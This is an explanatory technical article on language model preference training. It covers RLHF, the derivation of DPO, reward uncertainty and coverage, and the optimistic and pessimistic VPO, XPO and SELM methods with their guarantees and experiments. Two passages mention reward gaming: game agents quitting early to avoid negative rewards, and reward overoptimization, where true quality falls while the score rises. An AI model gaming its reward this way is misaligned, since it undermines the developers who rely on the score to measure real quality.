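# Optimistic exploration, pessimistic regularization and human queries in language model preference training

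## Preference training and the uncertainty in its reward estimates

Preference training is the stage of language model development in which developers adjust the model towards responses that people prefer. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text, and usually also supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick one, rather than writing answers themselves. An algorithm uses many such choices to estimate a numerical score, called the reward, for any response, and then shifts the model towards responses with high estimated reward. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model improves by trial and error, guided by the estimated reward.

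The reward estimate is based on a limited number of comparisons, mostly between the kinds of response the model already tended to give. A response unlike any of these still gets a numerical estimate, but nothing indicates that the number is a guess. A training algorithm can steer the model towards such responses to learn about them, steer it away from them, or have people compare them.

Learning from comparisons is older than large language models. Two research groups independently brought it into reinforcement learning in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). It was attractive because nobody had to write the reward by hand, which often goes wrong. For example, some game-playing agents learned to quit early to avoid negative rewards. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version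 for language models, in which labelers chose the best of four responses rather than comparing two, as is now usual.

### The training loop

Mathematically, a language model is a policy π that produces response y to prompt x with probability π(y | x). Training starts from a fixed model, the reference policy π_ref, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. Developers sample two responses to a prompt, show them to a person and record which one the person prefers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback on many models. When someone asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and comparisons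 also capture qualities such as tone, for which there is no single correct answer to imitate.

To get from choices to scores, the standard method assumes that every response has a true reward r*(x, y), which nobody observes, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

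In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one response to another is σ(d), where d is the first response's reward minus the second's and σ is the logistic function. Two equally good responses are each preferred half the time. A response is preferred 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. People therefore sometimes pick the worse response, most often when the two rewards are close.

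The reward model is a function r(x, y) fitted to the choices. In practice it is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Writing y_w for the response that the person chose and y_l for the one rejected, training adjusts r to minimize the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

which amounts to making the recorded choices as probable as possible. The policy then trains against the fitted reward. For each prompt the objective is to maximize

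E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over responses y that the policy produces. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the same responses, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and β sets its price. Developers commonly use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that samples responses, scores them and raises the probability of the better ones in small steps. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. It is an imperfect safeguard, since true quality can fall while the score still rises (reward overoptimization).

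### From the objective to direct preference optimization

The penalized objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].

Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of

E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β].

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β). The policy now stands over π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). These weights do not sum to one, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing them by their sum over all responses, Z(x), makes them one:

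π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The remaining quantity to minimize is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference policy with each response's probability reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces the better response 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, the default for Rafailov and colleagues, it does so more than 99.99% of the time. When the penalty is this weak, a modest error in the reward can determine nearly everything the model produces.

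Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, far too many to compute. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets round this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

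−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

Training needs neither a separate reward model nor samples from the policy. The policy's probabilities, relative to those of the reference policy, serve as an implicit reward. Training on each comparison raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the rejected response had the higher implicit reward.

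### What the labels leave undetermined

The cancellation in the DPO derivation occurs because preference probabilities depend only on differences between rewards for the same prompt. Adding any constant c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x leaves these differences unchanged. For example, rewards of 0.7 and 0.5 differ by 0.2, as do 5.7 and 5.5. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward, however many are collected. The constant does not change the optimal policy either, because the factor exp(c(x)/β) multiplies both the weight of each response and Z(x), so it cancels.

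The ambiguity is harmless for standard training, but it matters when a method uses the level of the reward as a signal. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, point out that an algorithm that favors reward functions under which the best policy earns a lot can satisfy that preference by adding a constant, without any evidence. They prevent this by requiring the average reward over a fixed distribution of responses to be zero. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* similarly normalizes rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's responses.

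With the level fixed, two kinds of uncertainty remain. One is the randomness of individual labels. If the true rewards of two responses are 0.7 and 0.5, people choose the better one only 55% of the time, and more data will not change that percentage. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. With few comparisons, nobody can tell whether the difference in rewards is 0.2, 0.6 or negative. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods of measuring reward uncertainty, notes that under the Bradley–Terry model all uncertainty about the reward is epistemic, because the model puts the randomness entirely in the labels. Some researchers treat the reward as noisy too. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), for instance, fits a distribution of rewards to each response, and both inconsistent labels and unfamiliar responses can widen that distribution.

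A standard reward model returns a single score for a response. As Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, fitting such a model to comparisons yields no measure of how far to trust that score. Training several models makes the uncertainty visible. In an experiment in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained independently on the same dataset with identical settings gave different scores to the same response. Part of this spread can come from the arbitrary constant in each model's scores, which can differ even between models that agree about every comparison. Disagreement about the difference in score between two responses is therefore a better sign of missing data.

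### Coverage, and where new comparisons come from

Epistemic uncertainty does damage when the policy produces responses that are rare in the data. Coverage measures how well the data represent what a given policy would produce. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) defines it using the largest ratio between a response's probability under that policy and its probability under the source of the data. If the source produces a response once in a thousand times and a new policy produces it 30% of the time, the ratio is 300. A dataset of 500 comparisons contains 1,000 responses, so this response will appear in it about once. Almost a third of the new policy's output then depends on a reward estimate based on almost no data.

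DPO is particularly vulnerable to gaps in its preference data. Song and colleagues construct a case with three possible responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, in which the data never contain y₃. As an illustration, suppose y₁ and y₂ are equally good and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. A policy that keeps this split fits the comparisons perfectly, but so does one that gives y₁ and y₂ 5% each and y₃ 90%, because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of y₁ and y₂. In two-stage RLHF, the KL penalty applies to responses drawn from the policy as it trains, so a drift towards y₃ would be penalized immediately. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs data covering every policy it might return, while RLHF with a bounded reward model needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL distance of the reference. Real language models rarely give any text a probability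 of exactly zero, so in practice the failure is a matter of degree.

Coverage depends on whether new labels can be added during training. Offline preference training uses a fixed set of comparisons. In online preference training, people, or sometimes another model, label new comparisons as the policy changes. (Usage varies. Song and colleagues call PPO "online" because it samples new responses, even when its reward model was trained on a fixed dataset.) *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same divide in reinforcement learning generally. An online learner has to balance exploration (gathering information) against exploitation (using what it already has). An offline learner cannot explore, and its main difficulty is limited coverage.

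The simplest way to collect new comparisons, called passive exploration, is to sample responses from the current policy without favoring unfamiliar ones. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyze DPO in rounds, each with a fresh batch from the latest policy. A better policy produces responses closer to those of the optimal policy, so the next batch is more informative. In a simplified model with Bradley–Terry preferences, they prove that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. For any method that learns only from the starting policy's responses, the worst-case error falls no faster than the inverse square root of the number of comparisons. The exponential guarantee requires every batch to exceed a size that depends on coverage. This threshold can be enormous when the starting model almost never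 produces the responses that people would like best, and passive exploration can address that only by collecting more samples.

### Optimism, pessimism and queries

Suppose a reward model comes with a measure of its uncertainty and estimates the reward of answer A at 0.7 ± 0.1 and answer B at 0.5 ± 0.4. A's true reward plausibly lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and B's between 0.1 and 0.9. Standard training uses only the point estimates, 0.7 and 0.5, so it favors A.

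An optimistic method compares the upper ends, 0.8 against 0.9, and tries B. A pessimistic method compares the lower ends, 0.6 against 0.1, and keeps A. With the formula for the optimal policy, the size of the effect is easy to work out. If A and B are the only possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy, then β = 0.1 gives these results:

| Reward used in training | A | B | Share of A in the optimal policy |
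|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.7 | 0.5 | 88% |
| Upper end (optimism) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 27% |
| Lower end (pessimism) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 99% |

A query asks a person to compare A with B, without changing the policy for the moment. *RewardUQ* bounds the chance that a person prefers A by comparing the top of A's reward range with the bottom of B's, and then the reverse. The bounds here are 43% and 67%, so the current data do not settle which answer is better. One label will not settle it either, because labels are random. If the rewards really are 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B, it takes roughly 400 labels on this pair alone to distinguish the 55% preference for A from an even split with reasonable confidence. If B's reward is really 0.1, about 40 are enough. Reward models also learn from similar pairs, which reduces the number of labels needed on each pair, but human labels are expensive, so it matters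 which pairs people are asked to compare.

Optimism suits data collection because new data correct its mistakes. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook on repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, observes that an option can have a high upper end because its average so far is high or because it has had few trials, and that both are grounds for trying it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, similarly argues that the optimistic guess is either right and earns a large reward, or wrong and soon ruled out by new data. In the standard algorithm, the width of the range shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so sixteen times as many trials would narrow B's ± 0.4 to ± 0.1. If B's average were then 0.3, its upper end would be 0.4, below anything plausible for A, and an optimistic method would drop it.

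A fixed dataset provides no new data to correct wrong estimates. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) shows that overestimates then do more harm than underestimates. Underestimates matter little as long as at least one good option keeps a fair score. But a single large overestimate is enough to lead the method to a bad choice, because it picks the highest score, and the highest scores are often overestimates. Suppose the method compares answer A, at 0.7, with a thousand poor answers that each have a true reward of 0.3, and the estimates for the poor answers have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of those thousand estimates will typically be near 0.95, so a method that trusts its estimates will choose that answer over A. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each estimate removes most of this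 danger.

A pessimistic method would fail to discover an answer B whose reward really was 0.9, but a method that cannot collect labels could not have found that out anyway. Mei and colleagues write optimism and pessimism as one objective with a switchable sign, which they set to optimistic if new comparisons can be collected and pessimistic if they cannot.

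## One objective whose sign switches between optimism and pessimism

The objective with a switchable sign is that of value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), which Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) introduce in the paper of that name. It adds one term to the ordinary reward loss. Write ℓ(r) for that loss, summed over all comparisons, and J*(r) for the best result any policy could achieve on the KL-penalized objective if r were the true reward:

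J*(r) = max over π of { E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }.

VPO picks the reward function that minimizes

ℓ(r) − s · α · J*(r),

where α > 0 sets the strength of the bias and s is +1 online and −1 offline. Many reward functions fit the comparisons about equally well. The plus sign selects one under which some policy would do very well, and the minus sign selects one under which even the best policy would do rather badly. The policy then trains against the selected reward as usual. Online, both steps repeat after each new comparison between two of the latest policy's responses.

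### Reward-biased maximum likelihood

The online version revives an idea from control theory. Engineers in the 1970s wanted to control a system while still learning how it worked. An obvious method was to estimate the system by maximum likelihood and act as if the estimate were correct, but this corrects overestimates of an option's value while leaving underestimates in place. Suppose a learner estimates the value of answer A at 0.7 and answer B at 0.5, when B is really worth 0.9. It keeps choosing A, the results keep confirming the 0.7, and the estimate for B never changes. If the learner had overestimated B instead, it would have tried B and corrected the estimate.

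*Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Hung, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) describes the remedy that Kumar and Becker proposed in 1982, which adds a term α(t)·J(θ) to the log-likelihood. J(θ) is the best reward attainable if θ describes the system. The weight α(t) grows without limit, but more slowly than the number of observations t, so the evidence eventually outweighs the bias. The method is optimistic, like the better-known upper confidence bounds, but leads to very different formulas. According to *Exploration Through Reward Biasing* (2019), nobody had analyzed how much reward the method loses while learning in the nearly four decades since its introduction.

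*Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Hung and Hsieh, 2022) applied reward-biased estimation to neural networks. *Maximize to Explore* (2023) used a single objective, value minus a weighted loss, for reinforcement learning in general. VPO's proof of its online guarantee follows that work. VPO applies the idea to preference comparisons and adds a pessimistic version for offline training, in which the sign of the value term is reversed.

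### Deriving the policy form

As written, VPO requires maximizing over all policies for every candidate reward function. Substituting the formula for the optimal policy removes this step, much as in the derivation of DPO.

The level of the reward has to be fixed first, because adding a constant to every reward raises J* without changing ℓ. The fixed distribution that Cen and colleagues use for this, over which the average reward must be zero, is called the calibration policy, π_cal:

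E[r(x, y)] = 0 for y drawn from π_cal.

Any other number would work equally well. With the constraint, J* measures how much better the best policy could do than the calibration policy, and comparisons give information about that gap.

Now let π_r be the best policy for a reward r. Rearranging its formula gives, for every response y,

r(x, y) − β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = β log Z(x).

The left side is the quantity that J* averages over responses from π_r. The right side does not depend on y, so the average comes out the same for responses from any other source. Taking them from π_cal gives

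J*(r) = E[r(x, y) − β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))] for y drawn from π_cal.

The reward part averages to zero under the constraint, which leaves

J*(r) = −β · E[log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))] for y drawn from π_cal.

The earlier case of two responses with rewards of 1 and 0 confirms this. At β = 1, the best policy produces the first response 73% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.73 and its KL penalty is 0.11, so J* is 0.62. If the calibration policy always produces the second response, the constraint holds. The best policy gives the second response a probability of 27%, compared with 50% under the reference policy, and −log(0.27/0.5) is also 0.62.

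Substituting this into the objective, and expressing the reward through the policy as DPO does, gives the VPO loss:

(sum of the DPO losses) + s · α · β · E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))] for y drawn from π_cal.

The objective no longer needs the constraint, because adding a suitable constant to any policy's implicit reward makes that reward satisfy it. The extra term requires only the policy's probabilities for a sample of calibration responses, and calculating these probabilities takes little compute.

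### Away from the calibration policy, or towards it

In online training, the loss falls when the policy makes calibration responses less likely. Other responses then become more likely, and these can include responses that nobody has compared. In offline training, the sign is reversed, so the policy learns to make the calibration responses more likely.

In the example from Song and colleagues, the data never contain y₃, so DPO gives the same loss to a policy that produces y₁ and y₂ 50% of the time each and one that produces them 5% each and y₃ 90%. Suppose the calibration policy produces y₁ and y₂ equally often. Moving from the first policy to the second lowers the log-probability of both by log 10, about 2.3. Offline VPO therefore adds about 2.3αβ to the second policy's loss, which favors the first policy. Online VPO subtracts the same amount, so the policy moves to y₃ and the next round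 collects labels there. The online loss keeps falling as the probability of y₃ approaches 100%. The theory avoids such cases by assuming bounded rewards, while in practice a small α and a limited number of training steps limit how far the policy moves.

The effect of the offline term depends on the calibration policy. If the calibration policy equals the reference policy, the term becomes a penalty of αβ · KL(π_ref ‖ π). Its arguments are in the reverse order from the usual KL penalty, so it averages over the reference policy's responses and becomes large when π gives some of them very low probability. If the calibration policy instead consists of the responses people chose, the offline term trains π to imitate those responses.

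### Uncertainty without confidence intervals

Using the upper or lower end of a range requires knowing how wide the range is. Statisticians have formulas for this width for simple models, but reliable confidence intervals are extremely hard to construct for large neural networks. Cen and colleagues give this difficulty as a main reason why earlier preference-training methods used neither optimism nor pessimism.

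VPO gets the same information from the likelihood. Changing a response's reward raises ℓ more steeply when the response appears in many comparisons, because more of the recorded choices become less probable. The same bias therefore shifts uncertain estimates further than well-established ones.

The earlier example, with answer A at 0.7 ± 0.1 and answer B at 0.5 ± 0.4, shows how much further. Treat the ranges as standard deviations, and let the calibration policy always produce a third answer, whose reward is then zero. Near the best fit, moving an estimate by d raises ℓ by about d² / (2 · SD²), while J* changes with each answer's reward at a rate equal to that answer's probability under the best policy. The two effects balance at a shift of α · SD² · π_r(y). For equal probabilities, B moves 16 times as far as A. With β = 0.1, α = 3 and three answers that are equally likely under the reference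 policy, the results are:

| Sign | Reward of A | Reward of B | Share of A in the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.70 | 0.50 | 88% |
| Optimistic | 0.70 | 0.94 | 9% |
| Pessimistic | 0.67 | 0.45 | 90% |

The optimistic sign reverses the choice, while the pessimistic sign barely changes it. This kind of pessimism lowers a response's reward only to the extent that the policy produces that response, and the policy already rarely produced B. Using the lower end of each range, as in the previous section, would have cut B's reward to 0.1.

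The objective still uses a confidence region implicitly. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that the optimistic version amounts to maximizing J* over reward functions whose log-likelihood is within some margin of the best fit. For the offline sign, Cen and colleagues prove a matching result, that the learned policy has the best worst case over reward functions that fit nearly as well as the best one. In both cases α determines the size of the region, so practitioners only have to choose α rather than construct the region themselves. Cen and colleagues do not give a rule for choosing α without prior information, leaving that to future work.

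### Guarantees for linear rewards

Both of VPO's guarantees assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known, fixed features of the prompt and response, so training only has to learn a weight vector of length at most C. A language model changes its internal features as it trains, so the guarantees apply to it only by analogy.

The online guarantee concerns regret, which is the total shortfall, over T rounds, between the policies used and the best policy. With high probability and a suitable α, regret is at most of order

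exp(2C + C/β) · √(κdT),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where κ is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the calibration policy and under the reference policy. Regret that grows with √T means that the average shortfall per round shrinks as 1/√T, the same rate that upper confidence bounds achieve when the learner observes rewards directly.

The factor in front is a serious weakness. With C = 1, it is about 20 when β = 1 but about 163,000 when β = 0.1. In the second case, even with κ and d equal to 1, the bound on the average shortfall stays above 1 for about 26 billion rounds. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, point out this exponential dependence on the KL penalty and avoid it in the guarantee for a similar method. Li and Yan construct a case in which VPO does need exponentially many rounds, so the dependence is not just an artifact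 of the proof.

In the offline setting, with N comparisons and α = √N, the gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks as 1/√N if the data have sufficient coverage. A small β does not worsen this result. In a linear model, a comparison is informative about a feature only if the two responses differ in it. One part of the bound is large when the best policy's responses depend on features that rarely differed in the data. Another part is large when the learned policy differs from the calibration policy in such features. This second part makes the guarantee weaker than one that requires coverage of the best policy alone, because the learned policy is not known before training.

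### Experiments

Cen and colleagues first tested VPO on artificial problems with known rewards. One had a single prompt and ten responses with random rewards between 0 and 1. The other had varying prompts, 50 responses and a reward that was linear in ten features. Each online round added five comparisons, and the results are averages over 50 runs. With a well-chosen α, optimistic VPO had slightly higher regret than plain maximum likelihood in the first 100 rounds but lower regret in the long run. On fixed datasets of various sizes, pessimistic VPO consistently came closer to the best policy than maximum likelihood did. But these problems were easy to explore. In the ten-response problem, every response had a probability of at least 4% under the reference policy, so even passive exploration would soon have found the best one.

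The first language model test of the optimistic sign used TL;DR, a task in which a model summarizes online posts. The policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and a larger version supplied the labels in place of people. Cen and colleagues trained it for 5,000 steps with α at 0.01 or 0.1, shrinking with the square root of the number of steps, and compared its summaries with those of online DPO:

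| Starting α | VPO wins | Ties | VPO loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44.67% | 14.31% | 41.01% |
| 0.1 | 44.98% | 14.31% | 40.70% |

Excluding ties, VPO won about 52% of the time. Cen and colleagues conclude that stronger exploration gives better results, but the two settings differed by only 0.3 percentage points, which is very weak evidence. The larger α also made training progress less steady, which they attribute to more varied data.

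In a second online test they trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, in three rounds on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, again with labels from a model. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers the answers to those of a fixed stronger model, with a correction for length, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10:

| Round | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, VPO | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, VPO |
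|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53% | 22.53% | 7.53 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 22.12% | 21.84% | 7.55 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 22.19% | 22.15% | 7.46 | 7.61 |

VPO led DPO by two points on AlpacaEval after one round but no longer led after the second. The comparison also favors VPO somewhat, because the DPO figures come from an earlier study, while the VPO figures are the better results from two ways of ranking responses. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) later ran three rounds of each method and found no clear advantage for VPO in win rate against the starting model. With Mistral-Instruct, VPO reached 78.57% and DPO 78.42%. With Llama-3-8B, VPO reached 71.61% and DPO 73.11%.

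Cen and colleagues tested the pessimistic sign on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,119 training questions, they paired the correct answer with each of three wrong answers, which gave 3,357 comparisons. They trained Flan-T5-XL and two sizes of Llama 2, all from 2022 or 2023, and tested them on 1,172 other questions. DPO's accuracy declined after about the first 1,000 of 3,000 training steps, while VPO's held up. VPO also did better than identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that does not rely on the Bradley–Terry model.

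The choice of calibration policy makes these language model results hard to interpret. On ARC-Challenge, the calibration policy used the correct answers, so the pessimistic term was extra training on those answers, which could stabilize DPO even if pessimism has no effect. In the online tests, it used the rejected responses, so the optimistic term pushed the policy away from responses already judged worse. The theory, however, requires a calibration policy independent of the algorithm. Comparing these results with VPO runs whose calibration policy was unrelated to the labels would have separated the effect of optimism or pessimism from the effect of training further on the labels.

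## Exploration bonuses added to direct preference optimization

In May 2024, three research groups proposed nearly the same addition to online DPO, in methods called VPO, exploratory preference optimization (XPO) and self-exploring language models (SELM). With passive exploration, labelers almost never see the best response if the policy almost never produces it. All three methods address this weakness.

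### How passive exploration gets stuck

Xie and colleagues, who developed XPO, show how badly online DPO can explore using a problem with one prompt and two responses. Response A has a reward of 1 and response B a reward of 0.5. The reference policy produces A with probability exp(−1/(8β)), which at β = 0.01 is about once in 268,000 samples. Online DPO draws both responses from the current policy, which starts as the reference policy, so nearly every pair consists of two copies of B. Comparing a response with itself gives a DPO loss of log 2 under any policy, so these pairs don't change the policy, and it keeps producing B.

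Their Proposition 2.1 shows that for any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which online DPO can stay at least 1/8 below the best KL-penalized score for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. In the proof, this happens with a probability of about 37%. At β = 0.01, the shortfall is larger than 1/8, because the best policy scores 0.875 (a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.125) and the reference policy scores 0.5.

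The number of rounds depends very strongly on β:

| β | Rounds for which online DPO can stay stuck |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 |
| 0.03 | 32 |
| 0.02 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 134,000 |

Each round in the proposition is a single comparison, while practical runs collect thousands at a time. The common setting of β = 0.1 is outside the proposition's range. The danger is therefore limited to cases with a weak KL penalty and a good response that the starting model almost never gives.

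*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that without any bonus, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds. This does not contradict the earlier results, because the bound includes a factor of exp(9/β), which is about 8,000 at β = 1 and about 10³⁹ at β = 0.1. A strong penalty (large β) keeps the best policy close to the reference policy, where ordinary sampling will find it.

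### Exploratory preference optimization

XPO starts with the reference policy and an empty dataset. Each round has three steps:

1. For a new prompt x, draw one response y from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the reference policy.
2. Get a label for the pair and add it to the data.
3. Choose as the next policy the one that minimizes (sum of the DPO losses) + α · (sum of log π(ỹ | x) over all reference responses so far).

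At the end, XPO returns the best-scoring of its policies, which developers can identify using validation data. With α = 0, XPO is almost the same as online DPO. Its bonus is the same as VPO's online term, apart from a factor of β, when VPO uses the reference policy as its calibration policy.

The other change is to draw ỹ from the reference policy. Xie and colleagues report that if both responses come from the current policy, the method can fail to explore at small β, even when the reference policy has good coverage. Their guarantee also holds for any other fixed source of ỹ.

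It is not obvious why making reference responses less likely should count as optimism about reward. The reason is the identity from VPO's derivation, written here for the true reward and its best policy π*:

r*(x, y) − β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = V*(x),

where V*(x) is the best attainable KL-penalized score, equal to β log Z(x). Xie and colleagues prove this for text that a model writes one token (word or part of a word) at a time. It holds for every complete response because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. In settings where chance also affects what happens next, it can fail.

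If we replace π* with another policy π, and y with a reference response ỹ, the left side gives the attainable score implied by π. The reward r* and the reference probability do not depend on π, so each drop of 1 in log π(ỹ | x) raises this implied score by β. By favoring low probabilities for reference responses, XPO favors policies that imply that responses much better than the reference ones exist.

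In the two-response problem at β = 0.01, the reference policy implies a best score of 0.5, meaning that nothing beats B. The best policy produces B with probability e^(−37.5), which implies a best score of 0.5 + 0.01 × 37.5 = 0.875, the correct value. After one comparison of B with B, the two policies have the same DPO loss, but the bonus lowers the best policy's total loss by 37.5α. Xie and colleagues' construction allows only these two policies, so XPO switches to the best one after this one comparison.

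Suppose A's reward were actually 0. XPO would make the same switch and start comparing A with B. People would prefer A 38% of the time, while the policy predicts 62%. This error adds about 0.09 to the DPO loss per comparison, while the bonus is 37.5α. XPO would therefore return to B only if α were below about 0.0025. With a larger α, it would keep producing the worse response however many labels it collected. The theory avoids this by making α proportional to β/√T, where T is the planned number of rounds.

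### Coverability and the sample bound

Coverage compares a policy with the actual source of the data. Coverability replaces that source with the best one that anyone could design:

C_cov = min over μ of { max over π and y of π(y | x) / μ(y | x) },

where μ can be any distribution over responses and π any policy that training could return. In the two-response problem, a policy that always produces A has a ratio of 268,000 against the reference policy. But a source that produces A and B equally often keeps every ratio at or below 2, so C_cov is at most 2. The problem is easy for a learner that can choose what to try, and hard only for one that relies on the reference policy's samples.

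Xie and colleagues prove that, with high probability, XPO's final policy falls short of the best by at most an amount of order

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √(C_cov · log|Π| / T),

ignoring logarithms of T. R_max is the range of the rewards and |Π| is the number of policies that training could return. The result assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and requires the best policy to be among those candidates. It also requires every candidate's log-ratio to the reference policy to stay between −V_max/β and V_max/β for every response.

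This bound does not contain VPO's factor of exp(C/β), so it remains meaningful when the KL penalty is weak, but two other quantities can still make it useless. The factor e^(2R_max) is about 7 for a reward range of 1 but about 22,000 for a range of 5, and the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of this factor. Coverability can also be enormous. Its general upper limit is the number of possible texts, which is 10⁵⁰⁰ for 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. It is much smaller only if the candidate policies are few or give similar probabilities to the same texts.

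The theorem also assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the XPO loss, which gradient descent may not do. In a simple model, a response's log-probability is a linear score minus the logarithm of a normalizing sum. The DPO loss compares two responses to the same prompt, so the sums cancel and the loss is convex, with no poor local minima. The bonus uses one response at a time, so its normalizing sum remains and makes the bonus concave, and the combined loss can have several local minima. Xie and colleagues expect the optimization to get harder as β approaches zero, which is also where exploration matters most. The loss becomes convex only when β is at least roughly as large as the reward range.

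### Self-exploring language models

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, reach a similar loss from the reward side. SELM chooses the reward function that maximizes

−ℓ(r) + α · max over π of { E[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) },

with y drawn from π and y′ from the reference policy. This is a bilevel problem, because evaluating any one reward function requires solving for the best policy under it. Subtracting the reward of y′ cancels the arbitrary constant in the reward, which VPO handles with its zero-average constraint.

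As in VPO's derivation, the inner maximum equals −β · E[log(π_r(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x))], where π_r is the best policy for r. The reference probabilities do not change during a round, so the whole objective reduces to minimizing

(DPO loss) + αβ · E[log π(y′ | x)] for y′ drawn from π_ref.

The practical algorithm differs from XPO in two ways. First, the latest policy becomes the new reference policy after each round, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the model close to its starting point. Second, each training pair consists of the best and worst of three responses, one newly generated by the model and two from an existing preference dataset, so much of the data can come from responses that the model did not write.

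Zhang and colleagues argue that the SELM term makes exploration more selective. DPO by itself tends to lower the probability of the reference policy's responses, which favors unseen responses indiscriminately. They prove that the SELM term lowers the probability of responses from the policy that minimizes the implicit reward while staying close to the current policy π. But that policy weights each response by π · exp(−log(π/π_ref)), which equals π_ref. The theorem therefore only restates that SELM makes reference responses less likely. The bonus does not distinguish unfamiliar responses that might be excellent from obviously bad ones, so that distinction has to come from the comparisons.

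### The original experiments

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning. They trained it for three rounds, each with about 20,000 prompts, and a model of similar size provided the labels. The baseline was the same procedure with α = 0. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests in which a model judges the responses, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

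| After three rounds | Starting model | DPO | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.08% | 27.33% | 29.35% |
| Arena-Hard | 9.4% | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| GSM8K | 73.46% | 72.93% | 75.97% |

XPO led on all three, but Xie and colleagues caution that win rates on the chat benchmarks can differ by 3 to 4 points between runs with different random seeds. That is more than XPO's lead on either AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard.

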